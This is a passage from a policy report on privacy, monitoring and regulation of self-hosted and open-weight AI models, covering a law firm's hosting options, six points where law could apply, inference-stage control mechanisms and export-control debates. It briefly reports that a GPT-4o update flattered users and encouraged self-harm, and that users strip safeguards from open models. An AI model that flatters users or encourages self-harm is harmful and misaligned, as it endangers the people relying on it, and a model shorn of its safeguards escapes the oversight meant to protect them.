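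The limited evidence on how well organisations manage their own models is not encouraging. Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, warns that many of those adopting open-weight models for cost, privacy and control are not addressing the risks. The exposed and rarely upgraded Ollama servers described earlier also suggest poor management, though some of their owners were presumably hobbyists. Organisations also tend to use several models at once. In a 2025 survey of 100 corporate technology chiefs cited by OpenMined, 37% used five or more. When one model refuses an employee's request, the employee can often try another.

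Hugging Face knows far more about running models than most companies, but it still made ordinary security mistakes. According to noze, the company's security systems raised several alerts during the attack, but nothing combined them into an alarm serious enough to show staff what was happening. Afterwards the company arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day of the week. These failures were in its general security, not in GLM-5.2, but a private model runs on the same network as a company's other systems and depends on the same people.

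### A law firm's choice

Suppose a firm of 40 lawyers defends people accused of violent crimes. It wants a model to summarise police reports, witness statements and clients' messages, and is considering three arrangements: a business account on a standard hosted service, the same service with zero retention, and Gemma 4 31B on a server in its office.

| | Standard hosted service | Zero-retention contract | The firm's own server |
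|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the files | The firm's administrators; the host's staff in some cases, especially if software flags a file | The firm's administrators; the host's machines briefly, and its staff only under the contract's exceptions | The firm's administrators, and anyone who breaks in |
| Who must act on misuse or danger | Mainly the host, under its own rules; the firm controls its accounts | The host runs live filters; the firm may have to investigate longer patterns | The firm alone |
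| Who bears the loss from a leak | The client, then the firm; the contract usually limits the host's share | The same, but the host holds less that could leak | The client, then the firm, with no host to share the cost |

The standard service is the easiest to run, but it is poorly suited to these files. A client's message might read "I'll kill him when I get out", and the host's software can't reliably detect that a defence lawyer submitted it as evidence. It may flag the file, which could lead to longer storage, human review and, in the worst case, a referral to the police.

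Zero retention removes most of the stored copies. The firm should check the exceptions closely, especially OpenAI's for suspected child abuse images, because a defence firm may handle such evidence. The live filters may also block a summary of a violent statement.

With its own server, the firm can choose its filters and keep the files in the building. But it must also stop the server from showing one client's files to a lawyer acting for a co-defendant, and the administrator can probably read both clients' files. If a thief logs in with a paralegal's stolen password on a Saturday night and asks for summaries of every open case, a commercial host might notice. On the firm's own server, no one will notice before Monday unless the firm has someone on call.

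For a firm of this size, zero retention is probably the better default, with a small model on a disconnected machine for files that the filters reject or that no outsider should hold even briefly. Its lawyers should test that model on old cases before they need it, much as Hugging Face now advises security teams to have one "vetted and ready". A large hospital with technical staff on duty every night has a better case for running its own server for most work. Filters have affected medical work too. Before an update in August, Fable could switch to a weaker model even for ordinary questions, such as how to interpret lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update cut such switches on biology questions by about 85%. The update weakens one reason for a hospital to self-host, but it also shows that a host can change what its model will do for a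 doctor from one week to the next.

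## Proposals to regulate models that people run themselves

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, no company can monitor everyone's use of the model or take it back. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two OpenAI models in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with copies people have already downloaded of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face.

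Users can also remove a model's safeguards, as NTIA pointed out. Thousands of text models altered in this way already exist, and Casper and colleagues think developers can at best make removal laborious. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai, the company whose model Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in. In it, Tse, Galeev and colleagues add that a developer cannot trace harmful use or make anyone install a corrected version. A government that wants to reduce misuse therefore has to act before people download the model, or regulate the hardware, the software or the user.

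### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber abilities (reported in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Early in the year, Epoch AI estimated a similar gap of about four months in general ability. Casper and colleagues give a gap of six to twelve months, but they rely on studies from 2024 and 2025.

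The leading open-weight models are mostly far too big for a home. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*. It took first place in a public ranking for website coding, slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5. The calculation that gave 18.6 GB of memory for Gemma 4 31B gives, for Kimi K3:

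2.8 trillion parameters × 0.5 bytes × 1.2 = 1,680 GB

That is more than 50 times the memory of a good laptop, so nearly everyone who uses Kimi K3 needs a host or data-centre hardware. For this reason, Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

There seems to be no equally recent measurement for models that fit on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that the real gap may be longer, because developers may tune small models to do well on tests. Both laptop and hosted models have improved greatly since then.

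### Does watching hosts only move misuse elsewhere?

If OpenAI reads flagged chats and calls the police, a careful attacker can avoid this by running a model on his laptop. Critics can therefore argue that monitoring exposes the chats of millions of innocent people and catches hardly any attackers. The strength of this argument depends on what the attacker needs from the model.

For help with a cyberattack, the best open model is several months behind the best closed one, and a model that runs on a laptop is probably further behind. Monitoring hosted models therefore gives only a temporary advantage, because open models soon acquire the same ability. A few months may be enough for companies to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit, but they would be much less useful against a danger that nobody can repair quickly, such as instructions for a new pathogen. A man who wants to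 talk through an attack on his brother loses almost nothing by using Gemma at home, since the conversation does not require an especially capable model.

But people do not always move when they could. After OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar, she opened another ChatGPT account, although free local software was available. One case cannot show how common this is, but even substantial movement would leave hosts with something to find. In the earlier illustration, software and reviewers together identified 36 of 50 future attackers, or 72%. If 10 of the 50 switched to local models, the hosts would identify about 29:

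40 × 72% ≈ 29

If 25 switched, they would identify 18. The number of attacks prevented might fall faster than the number identified, because the people who plan most carefully are the most likely to switch and may also be the most dangerous.

Many others would only move to a different host. Running Kimi K3 requires a data centre, so for the strongest open models the more realistic worry is a host with lax rules, perhaps in another country. In a discussion of how to deal with misuse, Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) describes the firms that provide access to models as often "best positioned". That is a good argument for placing duties on everyone who hosts a powerful model for the public, whoever developed it. It does not apply to small models, which people can run without such a firm.

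### Six points where a law could apply

A law could apply at six points between the training of a model and the harm someone does with it. Laws at some of these points would reveal much more about private conversations than laws at others.

| Where the law applies | What it would reveal | Who would escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | Nothing about later users | Users of models that are already public, or that come from developers abroad |
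| The download site | Who took which file | People who have a copy or can find another site |
| The cloud company | Who the customer is and how much they rent | Anyone with their own hardware |
| The chip | Where it is and perhaps how hard it is working | Owners of older or ordinary computers |
| The software that runs the model | Potentially the whole conversation | Anyone who edits the software or keeps an old version |
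| The user's later conduct | Nothing until police have grounds to search | People whose plans nobody discovers in time |

Most proposals concern the developer. European law already requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, even if it publishes the weights. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes that the United States require safety testing for any model, whatever its origin. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports such testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, according to dri.es. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) would let a developer release more of a model as it provides more evidence of the model's safety. A voluntary framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai advises developers to set stricter limits for open releases than for closed ones, because a developer that publishes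 the weights gives up a host's ability to catch some misuse after release.

A developer might also run a model as a service for a few months and publish the weights only if it finds no serious misuse. Casper and colleagues call this staged deployment. People who use the model during the first stage would give up some privacy to make the later release safer, and the developer should tell them this.

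Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has greatly reduced what some models know about biological threats. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering had little effect on gpt-oss. It seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and it does much less to make a model polite or unwilling to help with harm. Filtering could make a model run at home worse at designing a pathogen, but it would hardly change a conversation about hurting a brother, because hurting someone requires no specialist knowledge.

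If a developer must pass a test before publishing model weights, the test is in effect a licence. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme anyway. That seems sensible, since a court might strike down a scheme without those protections after developers had spent years complying with it.

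### Download sites, cloud companies and chips

A download site can refuse to distribute a model, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. Once Britain's ban on abuse-image generators comes into force, such sites will have to remove any generators they discover. American politicians have discussed much broader restrictions. An article published on 3 September 2026 in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a dispute over proposals that included making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that sanctions were "on the table". Such liability could plausibly reach download sites such as Hugging Face as well as cloud companies that run the models.

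A lighter approach is a *know-your-customer rule*, which would require download sites to verify who their users are, as banks do with their customers. An article in Just Security, another national-security publication, objects that export controls on open models would force developers to make such checks, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse. The second objection is hard to answer, because a site that has verified that a user in Ohio downloaded Gemma still cannot see what he types into it. Gorwa and Veale, whose work Lee and colleagues cite, are more optimistic about regulating download sites if the sites have outside help in analysing models.

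Know-your-customer rules fit cloud companies better, because they have continuing relationships with their customers and can end them. Egan and Heim proposed such rules for companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI development. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a version for foreign customers, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed a year later. On 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim final rule, which an agency adopts before considering public comments. According to *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the rule addresses remote access by Chinese companies. It is therefore unlikely to affect a man who rents one server to run Gemma.

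A cloud company can check a customer's identity without reading the customer's conversations. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that these checks are harder to make for inference than for training. Training a large model involves a few identifiable customers running long jobs, while inference involves enormous numbers of small requests, many of which come from software.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everybody because it could not verify customers' nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why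 Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was difficult to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere.

Anthropic could have obeyed the order more narrowly if it had had a copy of every customer's passport, so such orders give hosts a reason to collect identity documents from everyone. They also give customers a reason to prefer downloaded models. A business that depended on Fable lost access without warning, but an order to Google could not have disabled a copy of Gemma on the business's own server.

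Governments could also build controls into chips. In an earlier paper, Ansari examined ways to track a chip's location, measure its power consumption, slow it down remotely or switch it off. He treats these as the fallback for models that run without a host. For home computers they remain proposals, and they suit data centres much better. Lee and colleagues found that llama.cpp, the program behind most popular local applications, supported 17 types of hardware by March 2026, including ordinary processors. To control local models, a chip rule would have to cover almost every new computer. Location and power readings also would not show whether a user was planning a murder or writing a detective story.

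### The software and the user

The program that runs a local model handles the conversation in plaintext, so a law aimed at this program could reveal far more of what users discuss than one aimed at chips or downloads. Lee and colleagues also want governments to pay more attention to such software, but their aim is to let people go on running models without depending on a few companies. Their academic recommendations are public funding to maintain the software, rules on compatibility, and scrutiny of hardware makers' influence.

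A government could instead require the software to scan conversations and report dangerous ones. In the United States, such a law would face the constitutional objections described in the discussion of the *Anderegg* appeal. It would also be easy to evade. The source code of llama.cpp is public, so a programmer could delete the scanner and share the modified version, and people could keep using old versions. The scanner would therefore remain mostly on the computers of people who had no reason to remove it. According to Lee and colleagues, individuals with no identifiable company affiliation wrote about 30% of the changes that the project accepted in early 2026, and no single government could enforce the law against all of them.

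The remaining option is to act only after someone does something wrong. Criminal law already works this way for most harms, whichever model the person used, and police found Steven Anderegg this way. This approach protects private conversations better than any of the other options, but it often comes too late. The prospect of a trial did not stop the Tumbler Ridge shooter, and she cannot be tried because she killed herself.

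A legislature can make it a crime to obtain a model, so that people can be punished before they use it. Just Security discusses a bill from Senator Josh Hawley that would ban trade in AI models with China. Congress has not passed it. Depending on its wording and on how prosecutors read it, such a ban might make it a crime to download Kimi K3, even for a harmless purpose such as translating recipes. The ban would be easier to enforce than a law about how people use models, because downloads leave a record, but it would punish many people who do no harm.

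### Ansari's twenty mechanisms

Several of these ideas appear in Ansari's September 2026 study of what governments could do about AI at the inference stage. Most existing rules concern training. The EU's threshold for systemic risk, for example, does not count the computation used to run a model. Ansari thinks this focus on training is increasingly inadequate, because a model can now become more capable without further training, for instance by working on a problem for longer or using tools.

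He identified twenty mechanisms, six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. He compared them with the documentation of four large providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) as of 22 May 2026, and rated each from "currently deployable" to "speculative". For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider was already using the underlying technology in a product. Two more could be ready in two or three years, two needed more research, and one was speculative.

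A second rater independently rated seven of the mechanisms, agreeing with the first on five and being one step more cautious on the other two. This is reassuring, but the check was small and the remaining ratings are one person's judgement. The ratings also depend heavily on what companies say about their own products. "Deployable" has a limited meaning here too. A host that counts each customer's tokens has the foundation for one of the fifteen mechanisms, but a regulator would still need a way to confirm that the host reports the counts honestly.

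Ansari also considered who might try to defeat each mechanism. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a moderately capable one, and three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that ran the model on its own machines. Further training could defeat safeguards built into a model, but separate controls, such as a filter run by the host, could still work afterward.

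The study treats consumer hardware as a gap in its coverage. The mechanisms mostly depend on a company between the user and the model, so Ansari did not rate them separately for local models. He writes that when someone runs a model on a laptop without a network connection, there is "no shared monitoring substrate at all", and he expects more use to fall into this gap as open models improve. The finding about fifteen mechanisms is therefore good evidence that governments could soon regulate large hosts, but not that they could regulate people who run models at home.

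Ansari's study raises doubts about the monitoring of queries even by hosts. He considers it "closer in legal architecture to communications surveillance than to financial reporting", and thinks it is unsettled whether existing privacy law would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful. Elsewhere he calls the rules against money laundering the closest model for inference, because banks also check very large numbers of small transactions. The comparisons are compatible because the banking rules show how monitoring might work, while the comparison with surveillance concerns how much it would intrude. Prompts can reveal much more than the amount and recipient of a bank transfer, including a person's feelings about their family and fears about what they might do.

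A regulator could avoid much of this problem by choosing carefully from the list. Ansari picks out seven mechanisms as the most useful to a national government: counting usage, identifying account holders, licensing access, filtering outputs, restricting where inference happens, limiting how fast a customer can send requests, and suspending access. Only filtering requires examining text, and software can do that without a human reader. The other six could help against someone who sends a million requests to find flaws in a bank's software, but not in the case of the quarrel, because the man would have a registered account and ordinary usage.

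### The dispute over restricting open weights

American export policy has so far been stricter about closed weights than open ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 rule that controlled the export of some closed models' weights but exempted any model whose weights were public. The Commerce Department began to withdraw the rule that May. The exemption had a practical basis, since it makes little sense to require an export licence for a file that anyone in the world can already download. Even so, it looks perverse because closed models are easier to supervise.

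The release of Kimi K3 revived the argument. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better models, a claim that *Open Models, Closed Minds* disputes. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, some officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged *distillation*, the practice of training one model on another's answers. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter opposing broad restrictions and arguing that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Ball's employer sells access to closed ones, so both sides' predictions deserve a little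 scepticism.

The positions in this debate overlap more than they appear to. After critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, Amodei denied it and described open models without dangerous abilities as a public good. Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but says developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The main disagreement is over how dangerous a model must be before a government may stop its release, who should decide, and whether stopping it would achieve anything.

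Several articles in Lawfare are mainly about that last question. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes weights, but only at "chokepoints" where a government can restrict access. The size of Kimi K3 suggests that data centres are chokepoints, though laptops clearly are not. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask what a ban on open weights would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect countries that want control over their own technology. They were still asking this in November, which shows how vague the proposals were. According to the September article in Lawfare, both sides take absolute positions, and it would be better to examine a model's risks component by component.

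The best practical argument against American restrictions is that users would switch to Chinese models. According to a second article in Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would spread Chinese models further. Hedlin makes the related argument that the US government should prioritize developing safer open models. Both arguments depend on China continuing to release its best models.

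China may not keep supporting the open release of its models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source", but in the same speech he asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance the two. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will probably not remain free to download. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls and interprets them as a possible shift away from China's long support for openness. The draft could change, and a final rule might cover only the strongest models.

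If China stopped publishing its best models, American restrictions would have more effect, because users would have fewer alternatives. The gap between open and closed models would probably widen, and duties on hosts would cover the most dangerous abilities for longer. Countries and companies that rely on Chinese weights could keep the models they have but would have to build or buy newer ones. None of this would affect models that people had already downloaded, which are good enough for most of the private conversations in this report's earlier cases.

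### Private models for dissidents

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Gladstein, 2026), published by the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues for private models from the perspective of people threatened by their own government. He imagines an activist in Iran, India or Thailand who needs help overnight to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her plan, a government can ask the company for it, and a spy or dishonest employee might steal it. She may not even be able to open a paid account, because many people under authoritarian governments lack a bank card that American companies accept. A downloaded model avoids all of these problems. The foundation has helped dozens of activists use AI, and Gladstein describes apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the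 internet is down.

Some of his claims are too strong. He writes that the activist can run a model on her computer with no fear of a leak, but police can seize the computer, and a model with web search sends queries over the network. He also calls open weights the only safe choice for such people, although a host with sealed hardware may be an alternative for those who trust it. He concedes that models small enough for a phone are not yet powerful enough to run the personal assistants that activists need, so an activist who owns only a phone still needs somebody else's computer for more demanding work.

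His example is still a serious objection to any law that would make local software report on its user. If Canada required every such program to recognise a planned attack and notify the police, each program would need a way to read the conversation, a list of things to look for, and a channel for sending reports. Iran could then order the same developers to add protests to the list and send the reports to Tehran. The developers might refuse, but the Iranian government could take the public source code and distribute its own version. It could distribute its own version today, but it would first have to write the scanner and persuade or force people to install it.

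The objection is weaker against rules that apply before a model is released. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen reveals nothing about the activist, and a model that refuses to help with pathogens can still help her organise a march. Such rules could harm her if they kept capable general models from being published at all, or if a government used its power over releases to demand that models refuse political requests. So it matters a great deal to her whether a licensing law covers a short list of catastrophic abilities or lets officials add to it as they please.
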